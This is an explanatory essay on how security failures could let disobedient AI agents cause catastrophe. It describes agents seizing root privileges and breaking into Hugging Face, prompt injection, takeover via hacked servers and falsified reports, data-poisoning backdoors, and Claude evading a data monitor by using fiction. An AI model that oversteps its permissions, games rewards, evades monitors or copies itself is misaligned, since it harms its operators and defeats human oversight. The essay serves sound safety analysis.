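# Cybersecurity as a route to catastrophic risk from disobedient AI systems

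## Disobedient AI and computer security: the basic ideas

Computer security, or cybersecurity, is the practice of ensuring that only authorized people can use computers, networks and data, and only in permitted ways. It has traditionally defended against outsiders who break in and insiders who abuse their access. It now also has to deal with *agents*, which are AI models set up to use tools to take actions, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps. Many companies now run agents, and one that can read a company's email or change its files can also leak or delete them, sometimes without any human wanting it to.

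People who study AI risk have mostly asked whether a powerful system would have the right goals, while a security engineer would ask what the system could access if its goals or instructions were wrong. Both questions apply to a disobedient AI system.

### Acting without permission

A *disobedient AI* is an AI system that acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it, or exceeds the permissions they gave it, for any reason. The term does not imply malice or consciousness, and it covers trivial cases as well as serious ones.

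In one training exercise at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent looked around and found that its browser had root privileges (root is the account that may do anything on a computer). It used them to overwrite the settings that control who else may act as root, gave itself that power, and changed the timestamp. OpenAI described the episode in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent finished its task without harming anyone, but it had no permission to take over the machine. It was also rewarded in training for doing so, which can make such behaviour more common.

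In the other basic kind of disobedience, called *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material an AI reads, and the AI follows them as if they came from its user. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an attacker emails a user instructions meant for the user's browser agent. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as authoritative, and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to the fact that a language model's inputs are also its commands. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and whatever text follows them as one string, with no strict boundary between them.

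Disobedience, as defined here, need not cause harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent deletes some itself. They turn out to be promotions, so she has lost nothing, but she had not authorised the agent to delete them. Starting from 44 documented cases, the researchers built 286 tasks around the difference between being able to do something and having permission to do it, and ran them with four models under various settings. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). These are not rates for everyday use, since every task put some pressure on the agent and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action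 open.

Whether an AI agent oversteps its limits depends a good deal on whether anyone wrote them down. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, harmless jobs in two versions. The agent never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of cases when that text was removed. So some disobedience is a failure to infer a limit that a human colleague would probably have taken for granted. In a test from *SNARE* (2026), four coding agents were asked only to move an old database to a new format, and all four also exposed the live system's passwords. Users also report cases that look deliberate, though less often. The reports sorted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include 498 of agents going beyond their task and 88 of agents bypassing or disabling safety or security controls to proceed.

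### How an agent runs, and where barriers can stand

The *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are at the bottom. They are stored in files on servers, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. The barriers are the usual ones for valuable files: encryption, restricted storage, and a short list of people and programs with access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes tighter control over access to weights among its new safeguards.

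A model's weights do nothing by themselves. A program called a harness sends the model a task as text, and the model replies with text that may include a request for an action, such as running a command. The harness passes the request to the right tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the work is done. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and harness the "brain" and the tools and the place where code runs the "hands". The harness can act as a barrier between the two by blocking certain requests, having a second AI model check them, or asking a human to approve them. Human approval is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the requests they saw, and paid less attention the more they saw.

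The code normally runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment in which an AI's actions are meant to have no outside effect. Often this is a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer running on a physical one. The sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can reach. Its network connection needs separate controls, because many tasks require something from outside. OpenAI's research sandboxes, for instance, could fetch software packages from an internal store, and some could view web pages through a controlled relay, so an agent could get what it needed without unrestricted internet access. But an agent might be able to escape through any of these connections.

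Agents also need *credentials*, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a computer that a user has certain permissions. In an early Anthropic design, the agent's code ran in the same place as its credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to find and reveal them. The engineers moved the credentials to a vault outside the sandbox. Now a go-between program takes the agent's request, fetches the right key and makes the call, so the agent never sees the key.

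Finally, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log in Anthropic's system, which records every model call, tool call and result and lets engineers reconstruct a whole run afterwards. A log acts as a barrier only if the agent cannot alter it and a person or program reads it in time to intervene.

*Containment* means all measures that limit what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. Training a model to behave well is different because it changes what the system tries to do. Anthropic makes the same distinction between defences inside the model, which shape what an agent tends to do, and barriers around it, which set what it can do. Defences inside the model can be good but incomplete. Claude Code's automatic checker catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. On one test of prompt injection, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7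 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

### How barriers give way

Security engineers describe barriers in terms of *permissions*, the things a given user or program may do. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone exceed their permissions, and an *exploit* is a working method of using one. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that someone uses before the software's maker knows about it, so the maker has had zero days to prepare a fix.

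An attacker can exploit even a small programming error. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a list of 100 numbers, and a faulty line of code writes to position 101. Some programming languages don't prevent this, so the code overwrites whatever is stored next to the list. If that is a value controlling what the program does next, an attacker who chooses what to write can take over the program. Williams-King and colleagues note that memory-handling flaws make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year.

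One estimate is that professional code contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program of 400,000 lines would contain between 6,000 and 20,000 bugs. Most bugs are useless to an attacker, but one can be enough. NASA got a program of that size down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four in all, at a cost of some $30 million a year. The most demanding alternative is *formal verification*, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, though the proof covers only that property.

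Many barriers fail without any flaw in the code. Someone switches on a connection that should have been off, or gives a password to a caller who sounds legitimate. The usual protection against both code flaws and human mistakes is *layered defence*, meaning several barriers in a row, combined with the rule of least privilege, which gives each user and program only the permissions its work requires. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two barriers that each miss one attempt in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent. But if one stolen administrator password opens both, the second adds no protection against the thief. OpenAI drew this lesson from the July incident and called in its report for overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks.

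### Goal failure and security failure

Goal failures and security failures can each happen without the other. A *goal failure* occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. One common form is *reward hacking*, getting a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as looking up the answers to a test meant to measure skill. A *security failure* occurs when a technical or human barrier fails to stop an action it was meant to prevent.

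| | Barriers hold | Barriers fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Obedient system** | Ordinary use. Harm is still possible if an authorised user asks for something harmful. | The system serves a thief, an intruder or a deceived user, or causes an accident because a safeguard was missing. |
| **Disobedient system** | The system tries something forbidden and gets nowhere. People may learn of the attempt, if they are watching. | The system does what its permissions rule out. How bad this is depends on what lies beyond the barrier. |

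An obedient AI system can still be dangerous, even when every barrier works. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 case in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. The system did as instructed and produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours.

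A security failure lets more people give such orders. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through a chain of breaches of other companies' tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. An attacker can also deceive an authorised user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt instructed the agent to read a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 trials. The agent received this request from its own user. Barriers can also fail without an attacker. A set-up mistake gave Anthropic's models internet access during a test, although their instructions had said they had none, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world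 systems during testing* (2026).

Disobedience has much less dramatic results when security barriers hold. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It tried to make the internal package store fetch outside material on its behalf, but failed. Had it succeeded, the same disobedience would have had wider effects. The extreme case is a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

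Some real cases involve both a security failure and disobedience. The agent that changed its timestamp pursued its task in a way nobody intended, but it could do so only because someone had left its browser with root privileges. The resignation letter began as a security failure and ended as disobedience. An intruder can also create the disobedience in advance. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI*, a research agenda on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an attacker could target the server that holds a model's training data and plant a harmful behaviour that appears only when the attacker supplies a trigger. It also suggests that an attacker could tamper with logs to hide a model's errors.

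### What "catastrophic" means

In the debate about AI risk, "catastrophic" means deaths on a mass scale or a lasting loss of human control over the future, a narrower meaning than when companies sometimes apply the word to a large data theft. Hendrycks and colleagues write of devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a similar threshold in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Someone might build one on purpose, or developers might produce one by mistake while trying to make something useful.

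Much of Bengio's discussion concerns a *superintelligent system*, meaning an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition of a catastrophe does not require such a system, since a less capable, obedient AI could also help someone deliberately cause mass deaths.

By this standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was a serious breach but far from a catastrophe. The agents gained administrator-level control of some of the company's production systems and copied private code. But Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, and people at both companies could still shut the agents out.

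## The argument and its assumptions

The argument that security failures could turn disobedient AI into a catastrophe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capable AI systems will disobey.
2. A disobedient system can do large-scale harm only through access that nobody meant it to have.
3. Today's computers, and the people who run them, let a good enough attacker gain that access.
4. Security failure is therefore a main route to catastrophe.

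The argument does not depend on why a system disobeys, because an agent that misread its instructions faces the same barriers as one that learned to cheat in training. This appeals to people who doubt that researchers will soon succeed at *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, since a barrier can stop a system even when its goal is wrong. But the claim that large harm always requires unintended access is very strong, and most people who take the argument seriously hold a weaker version of it.

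### How much depends on a breach

The strongest version of the argument holds that a disobedient AI could not cause a catastrophe without a security breach, so good enough security would prevent every such catastrophe. A more moderate version accepts that an AI could do great harm with the access it already has, but holds that a breach makes the harm much worse or much more likely. The weakest version holds that better security gives people time to notice the misbehaviour, retrain the system or switch it off. Anyone who holds only this version also needs a plan for using that time.

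The claim that a breach is necessary has fairly clear counterexamples. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts catastrophes by whether they follow a rogue deployment, which means any copy of a model that runs without its safety measures, including a copy run by a thief. Some of the catastrophes it lists involve no such copy. An AI could slowly sabotage the safety research it was helping with, or send an unsuspecting biologist DNA sequences that encode a pandemic virus. The safety measures would be running the whole time but would fail to detect the harm.

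The same essay gives a good reason to accept the moderate version. Amassing enough power to cause a catastrophe takes a lot of work, so an AI that isn't wildly superhuman would need many separate actions, and a monitor could catch it at each one. If a plan takes 1,000 actions and the monitor has only a 1% chance of catching each, the plan has about 1 chance in 23,000 of going unnoticed. Starting an unmonitored copy could be much quicker. The essay estimates that an agent with access to its own weights might need only twenty lines of code to do it, and the remaining 999 actions would then be unmonitored. The essay also allows for catastrophic plans that need only a few actions, such as corrupting the training data of the AI's successor.

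### What perfect security would buy

In 2022 a computer scientist who had lectured on secure software posted *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The scientist asked how much the risk from AI would fall if engineers removed nearly all vulnerabilities from important programs and replaced most of the world's old software. The replies covered most of the positions that people still take.

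One participant thought vastly better security was necessary to contain a misaligned AI but not sufficient, because the AI could still manipulate people. Another thought every benefit of security came from giving developers more time, and described two cases. In one, the leading developer pauses just short of a dangerous system to work on safety, and a rival steals the code and launches it. In the other, a prototype not yet as capable as a human escapes from a test environment before its developers notice anything wrong with it. In both cases, good security would give the developers a chance to use what they learned.

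A more hopeful reply was based on the uneven abilities of AI systems. A system might be better than any human at writing and attacking code but still be poor at handling physical objects. Secure computers would take away its main advantage. To make up for that in the physical world, it would have to run experiments, which take time and equipment however clever the experimenter is. A contrarian reply was that securing the world's computers could backfire by ruling out plans in which people use a weaker, controllable AI to hack and stop a dangerous project.

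Everyone in the discussion was guessing about systems that did not exist, and to answer the question they had to ignore how hard it is to secure anything. Still, hardly anyone defended the view that solving security would solve the problem, though the person asking had good professional reasons to hope it would.

### When one failure is enough

The case for treating AI differently from other security problems goes back at least to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The paper lists AI failures since 1959, including a false nuclear alarm in 1983 and a stock market crash involving trading software in 2010, and draws the general rule that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. It proposes a matching rule for security, that every security system eventually fails.

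Ordinary security teams try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but they can tolerate some. People lose money or privacy, or occasionally their lives, and the defenders learn from the attack and try again. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that a superintelligent system might allow no second attempt, so the people guarding it would have to prevent every successful attack. They consider this impossible and conclude that confining an AI can only delay the trouble.

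Their rule is weak because no record of success could refute it. They write that if a security system has not failed yet, one should just wait longer. We also can't learn much from a list of past failures about how soon the next will come or how bad it will be. A barrier that holds for fifty years and one that holds for a week both "eventually fail", but fifty years might be long enough to do something else about the problem. The standard of zero breaches applies only where a single breach is enough for disaster, which was not true of the break-in at Hugging Face.

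### Losing control without an escape

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that a computer breach would be the decisive step in an AI takeover. The visible part of a takeover, such as robots shooting people, would come late. By then the AI would already have done many things that its developers would have trained it not to do if they had seen them, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls are all software. One program adjusts the weights in response to human feedback, others inspect the model's internal workings, and others limit what it can do on the internet. An AI that hacked the servers it was running on could change any of these programs, and so could an AI that had the job of writing the next system's code and left flaws in it.

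Patel asked about an AI breaking out of isolation. Shulman replied that these systems are already connected to the internet and that the scenario doesn't require an escape. An AI that controlled its own servers might prefer to stay there. Giant data centres are few and easy to find, so an AI that escaped to another one would be noticed, whereas people would keep supplying electricity and new chips to a system that seemed to be working well. Its reports would look good because the AI would control the programs that produced them.

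This scenario is more worrying than a break-out because blocking the outgoing network connection would not stop it. It also requires more to go wrong, since the AIs must already want to take over and enough of them must cooperate that none exposes the rest. Shulman also thought that people could physically destroy the servers until the AIs either had their own infrastructure or controlled human society. In the first part of the interview, Shulman told Patel that the chance of an AI takeover was perhaps one in four or one in five, "depending on the day". That estimate covers takeover by any route, and Shulman gave no separate figure for hacking.

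Shulman also described a powerful remedy, which is to check a random thousand of an AI's actions and train against any bad behaviour found. Police who catch one criminal in a million deter nobody, but this training changes every copy of the AI's next version, so even a tiny sample can improve the behaviour of billions of copies. The remedy works only if the sample accurately represents the AI's actions and the training program does what its operators think it does, so it depends on the security of the computers involved.

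### A worked example

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times. The agent disobeys in 1 run out of 1,000, and 1 in 100 of the disobedient runs gets through the barriers. On average, that gives 1,000 disobedient runs and 10 breaches. If the runs are independent, at least one breach is nearly certain, because the chance of none is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about 0.00005.

More generally, with *N* runs, a disobedience rate *d*, and a breach rate *b* among the disobedient runs, the expected number of breaches is *N* × *d* × *b*. When the rates are small, the chance of at least one breach is close to 1 − e^(−*Ndb*). The company could lower either rate:

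| Change | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | over 99.99% |
| Halve either rate | 5 | 99.3% |
| Cut either rate a hundredfold | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Cut both rates a hundredfold | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Lowering either rate has the same effect on the result, so a company that cannot make its agent more obedient can get the same benefit from better barriers, and vice versa. This is probably the best simple reason for people who work on AI behaviour to care about security.

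The value of a small improvement in security depends on how much damage a breach does. If each breach does a moderate amount, halving the number of breaches halves the damage. But if a single breach would be fatal, reducing the expected number from ten to five achieves almost nothing, and improvements start to matter only as that number approaches one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are concerned with fatal breaches, while most security professionals work on breaches that do moderate damage.

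Growth in use can also cancel an improvement. If the company that cut one rate a hundredfold then does a hundred times as many runs, it is back to ten expected breaches. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment in general has this problem, because a tiny failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses, and that an AI that copies itself can turn one failure into many more.

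The example covers only breaches, which may not lead to catastrophe. If 1 breach in 10,000 did, ten breaches would carry about a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. Nobody has a good estimate of the fraction of breaches that would lead to catastrophe, and it surely rises with the abilities of the system that gets out.

### When the runs are not independent

The calculation assumes that disobedience and weak barriers coincide only by chance. A capable system might instead look for a hole in the barriers before it disobeys. Suppose 1 in 100 of the places where the agent runs has a hole it can use. An agent that disobeys 1,000 times at random will get through about 10 times, but one that disobeys 1,000 times only where it has found a hole will get through every time. Testers who measured how often the agent disobeys, and separately how often a random attempt succeeds, would have predicted about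 10 successes. They would also get less warning from the selective agent, because random attempts produce about 99 failures for every success and selective ones produce hardly any.

The security flaws may not be scattered at random either. Suppose every copy of the agent runs in the same kind of sandbox, which has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a usable flaw. Then either all 1,000 disobedient runs get through or none do. The expected number of breaches is still 10, but the chance of any breach falls from near certainty to 1%. So the original example can greatly overstate the chance of a breach while understating how bad the worst case would be.

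Agents can also spread a route among themselves. Großmann quotes an agent from the Hugging Face incident that recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Its decision to disobey evidently depended on what the others were doing.

A single human decision sometimes raises the disobedience rate in the runs that rely most on the barrier. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, points out that OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the safety filters that would normally stop such attacks. The sandbox had to contain the models without that protection, and Schneier calls the result a major security failure.

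Shared weaknesses can make estimates of the safety of layered defences just as inaccurate. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), five independent safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 100 all fail together only 1 time in 10 billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that defeats them all would make total failure at least ten million times as likely. Shared flaws are likely when one AI model writes a program, a copy of it defends the program and another copy tests it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that such copies tend to miss the same things, and cites evidence that the errors of different models also become more alike as the models become more capable.

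### What would make the assumptions false

| Assumption | It would be false if |
|---|---|
| Some capable AI systems will disobey. | Training made disobedience so rare that even billions of runs produced almost none, or the apparent cases were really badly specified jobs. |
| Large harm requires unintended access. | Ordinary permissions were enough, for instance because people had handed over the power willingly. |
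| A good enough attacker can get in. | Defenders fixed flaws faster than attackers could find them, or kept dangerous systems behind a few simple barriers that held. |
| A breach can lead to catastrophe. | People could reliably detect and reverse breaches before the damage spread. |
| Runs fail independently (needed only for the arithmetic). | The AI picked its moment, or many copies met the same flaw or shared a route. |

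The dispute over whether AI systems really disobey is partly about definitions. *Can AI actually go rogue*, an article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, accepts that AI will eventually deserve the label "rogue" but argues that the Hugging Face incident does not justify it. It says the system acted as one would expect given a vague objective and deliberately weakened safeguards, and it blames the design of the test. That criticism of the test is fair, but an agent that notes that an attack is out of bounds and proceeds anyway has disobeyed in the sense used here, even if the task was foolish.

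METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, a finding restated in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A few unauthorised agents running for a while would count as a minimal deployment, and people might find and stop them easily.

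People who break into systems for a living strongly support the claim that a good enough attacker can get in. In the 2022 LessWrong discussion, a participant with 25 years of full-time security work wrote that skilled testers hired to attack a large organisation will almost always reach their objective, given reasonable time and no artificial restrictions. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, describes the same experience at a series of employers, where testers succeeded "to an alarming degree". Neither source gives a success rate.

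The computer scientist who had posed the question objected that layered defences were improving. For example, an attacker who takes over the root account no longer controls the whole machine if it runs SELinux, a security feature that restricts even root. The security veteran replied that many administrators turn SELinux off because it is inconvenient, and that a single flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can both give an attacker root and defeat SELinux. The veteran added that on most real systems an attacker can expect to find a password in an unprotected file or some other careless setting.

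The veteran also distinguished between layers meant to slow an attacker down and layers meant to stop one. Layers that slow an attacker rely on the intruder needing human amounts of time to plan each step, so they lose much of their value against an AI that works far faster. Layers meant to stop an attacker work only if at least one of them has no flaw that the attacker can find. The veteran thought that being significantly faster than a human might be enough to defeat most real defences, even without superhuman skill at finding bugs.

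Both of these professionals were describing whole organisations, with thousands of machines and years of neglected maintenance. A test environment for an AI can be a much smaller target, with few connections and little software. Another participant in the discussion thought that the internet as a whole could not withstand a superintelligence, and that security work was useful only in narrow settings like this. But AI companies have not always secured their test environments. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blames avoidable human errors for AI models reaching real systems during security tests, including the set-up mistake at Anthropic, which arose from a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator.

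Weak systems persist partly because of cost. A participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that software failures cost tens of billions of dollars a year, while building all software to a mathematically verifiable standard would cost trillions because the work would take five to ten times as long. Buyers also find it hard to tell secure products from those that only claim to be. Others expected AI coding tools to lower the cost, which would weaken this part of the argument considerably.

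### Is training an adversary?

Some AI researchers want to apply security thinking to the way people train AI systems, well beyond sandboxes and passwords. The usual starting point is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the password file, and hides it in a protected part of the disk. A programmer with a security mindset also distrusts their own assumptions, and is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file.

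Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that this misdescribes alignment. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to improve its score, does not adapt to defeat its operators' methods, so a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time will continue to do so. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

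Pope also thinks that values can be good without surviving every possible attack. Anyone would behave badly under enough pain or starvation, and we don't conclude that nobody has good values. It matters more whether a person, or an AI, tries to stay out of such situations. Pope accepts that users will try to trick AI models and that a misaligned AI would be a real adversary, but the aim should be to avoid creating one.

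A critic replied that even if the training process is not an adversary, the AI it produces might be, and that developers need to ask how their plans could fail before they choose what to reward. Pope agreed that security thinking applies once an adversarial AI exists, but they still disagreed about how easy it is to end up with one. The critic thought most choices of reward and training data would produce a misaligned system, while Pope saw enormous progress in getting models to learn what people mean. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes a position close to the critic's, arguing that the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but that this is a big assumption.

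*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a strong learner can violate its trainers' assumptions without being hostile. In one of its examples, a biologist repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Some populations became less fertile, as one might hope, but others ate more of their eggs and larvae. In another example, developers reward an AI for writing good code and penalise it for any vulnerabilities they find. If the AI writes a vulnerability that they cannot detect, it gets the full reward, so the developers have trained it to hide flaws from them. Although no one intended harm, an attacker or the AI itself could later break into the program.

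Pope's objection is therefore strongest against the first premise. If ordinary training can make disobedience very rare, and the improvement lasts, lowering that rate may be a better use of effort than building barriers that attackers keep learning to get around. But the objection is a weak argument against building them at all, because barriers matter when a system is already working against its limits. Also, the 99% in Pope's example describes whole AI systems, while the worked example counted single runs. If 1 training effort in 100 produced a misaligned AI, every run of that AI would share the same bad values. One developer would then have a million runs to worry about, while most others would see no trouble.

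## How outsiders can turn an obedient AI against its owners

Even if training works as well as Pope hopes, and a developer's AI system never acts against the people responsible for it, an outsider could still steal the system, tamper with what it learns, or give it false orders. These attacks start with a security failure and don't require the developer to have made any mistake about the system's goals.

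### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without most of the safeguards that made it safe to release. The programs that screen requests, the logs and the means of closing an abuser's account all stay on the company's computers. The copy still tends to refuse harmful requests because of its training, but whoever holds the weights can adjust them. Removing that tendency usually takes little further training, and the model then obeys its new holder as readily as it obeyed the company.

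Much of the protection against misuse of an AI model can lie outside its weights. For example, anyone may use Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations must apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. In the previous version, these safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check for risky exchanges and block them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users of Mythos.

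The outsiders who got into an earlier Mythos model through other companies' tools could lose that access as soon as Anthropic closed the gap, but nobody can recall stolen weights. The owner may not even notice the theft, since copying removes nothing and the original keeps running. The best chance to catch the thief is while the data is leaving the company's systems. After that, the company can't see how the thief uses the copy. Security specialists grade the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it would stop, from amateurs to governments.

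The thief also needs computers that can run the model, which for the largest models means many expensive chips. Some developers publish the weights of capable models for free, so a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. Stolen weights are probably worth most to a government or a rival company, and a small criminal gang might do better with a free model.

### Poisoning the training data

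An attacker who cannot access a model's weights may still be able to influence its training data. Developers train models on more web pages, bought datasets and output from other models than they can read. *Data poisoning* means planting examples in this material so that the model learns something the attacker chose. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. The model otherwise behaves normally, so the developer's tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

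An attacker does not have to control a large share of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), no matter how much clean data the models were also trained on. More surprisingly, the paper's own experiments showed that clean data can be what makes the poison work.

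In the main experiment, researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

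More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of replies. The researchers found the same pattern with quite different material:

| Poisoned examples | Behaviour tested | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data | Mixed, but no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
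| Bird names no longer in use | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | Rare |
| Answers that game a grading rule | Misaligned answers to general questions | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Images of digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reads patched images of other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

Their explanation is that the poison by itself is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the German influence could belong to either. Training mostly links it to the task, which makes up much more of the example. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean examples contain the task without any German influence, so only the name can explain the difference.

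They turn this into a small statistical model. Let *p* be the number of poisoned examples, *n* the number of clean ones, and *q* a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The share of the hidden trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is then

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

where *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and nothing else, *L* is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it rises to 0.76, and with 100,000 unrelated ones it stays at 0.03. The first two numbers are close to the measured 0% and 72%, though the constants were free choices, so this is not much of a test. The formula also fails to explain why a large enough quantity of poison sometimes works without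 clean data, as about 50,000 lists did with a second model, Gemma-3-4b.

A developer who is unsure about a batch of data might check it by training a test model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues show that data can pass this check and still become harmful when combined with the rest. In sets of 30,000 number lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

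These experiments are far from an attack on a leading AI company. They used small models and fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, rather than the much larger first stage of training. Speaking German is harmless, and the rise in misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% is fairly modest. Unlike the bird-name experiment, the number-list trick also needs a teacher with the same starting weights as the model under attack. Outsiders don't normally have such a teacher for a private model unless they have stolen the model.

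The more worrying variant used number lists written by a misaligned teacher, so a person screening the data for harmful content would have seen only numbers. When the clean lists came from the original model, misaligned answers peaked at 33.6% of the student's responses to prompts mentioning Michael.

### Getting harmful data past a screen

Developers screen training data, and researchers at Anthropic tested whether an AI could get harmful data past such a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the misaligned behaviour into fiction and role-play.

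The method relied on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow material can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) describes one dataset of stories about natural beekeeping that treated human intervention as an intrusion. Models trained on it later called human oversight of AI a "surveillance device on cognition". Models trained on a different dataset, about workers who secretly controlled small details of a system, drafted exemptions from compliance rules for themselves and in a few tests tried to copy their own weights. The monitor judged examples one at a time, and few looked bad enough to flag.

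Voss writes that the evasion worked in every run, which sounds stronger than "given enough attempts", but both could be true if each run allowed many attempts. The attacker had a big advantage, because a real outsider would not usually have the company's own monitor to practise on. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and testing the finished model might well have revealed the problem, since these models misbehaved without a secret trigger. Voss says the team now plans to work on misalignment that doesn't show directly in a model's output.

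The experiment is also an example of an obedient AI doing the attacker's work. Claude followed instructions throughout, and it could try far more ideas than a human team would have had time for. In August, before either of these results came out, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. I expect the next version to need a longer argument.

### Giving orders to someone else's agent

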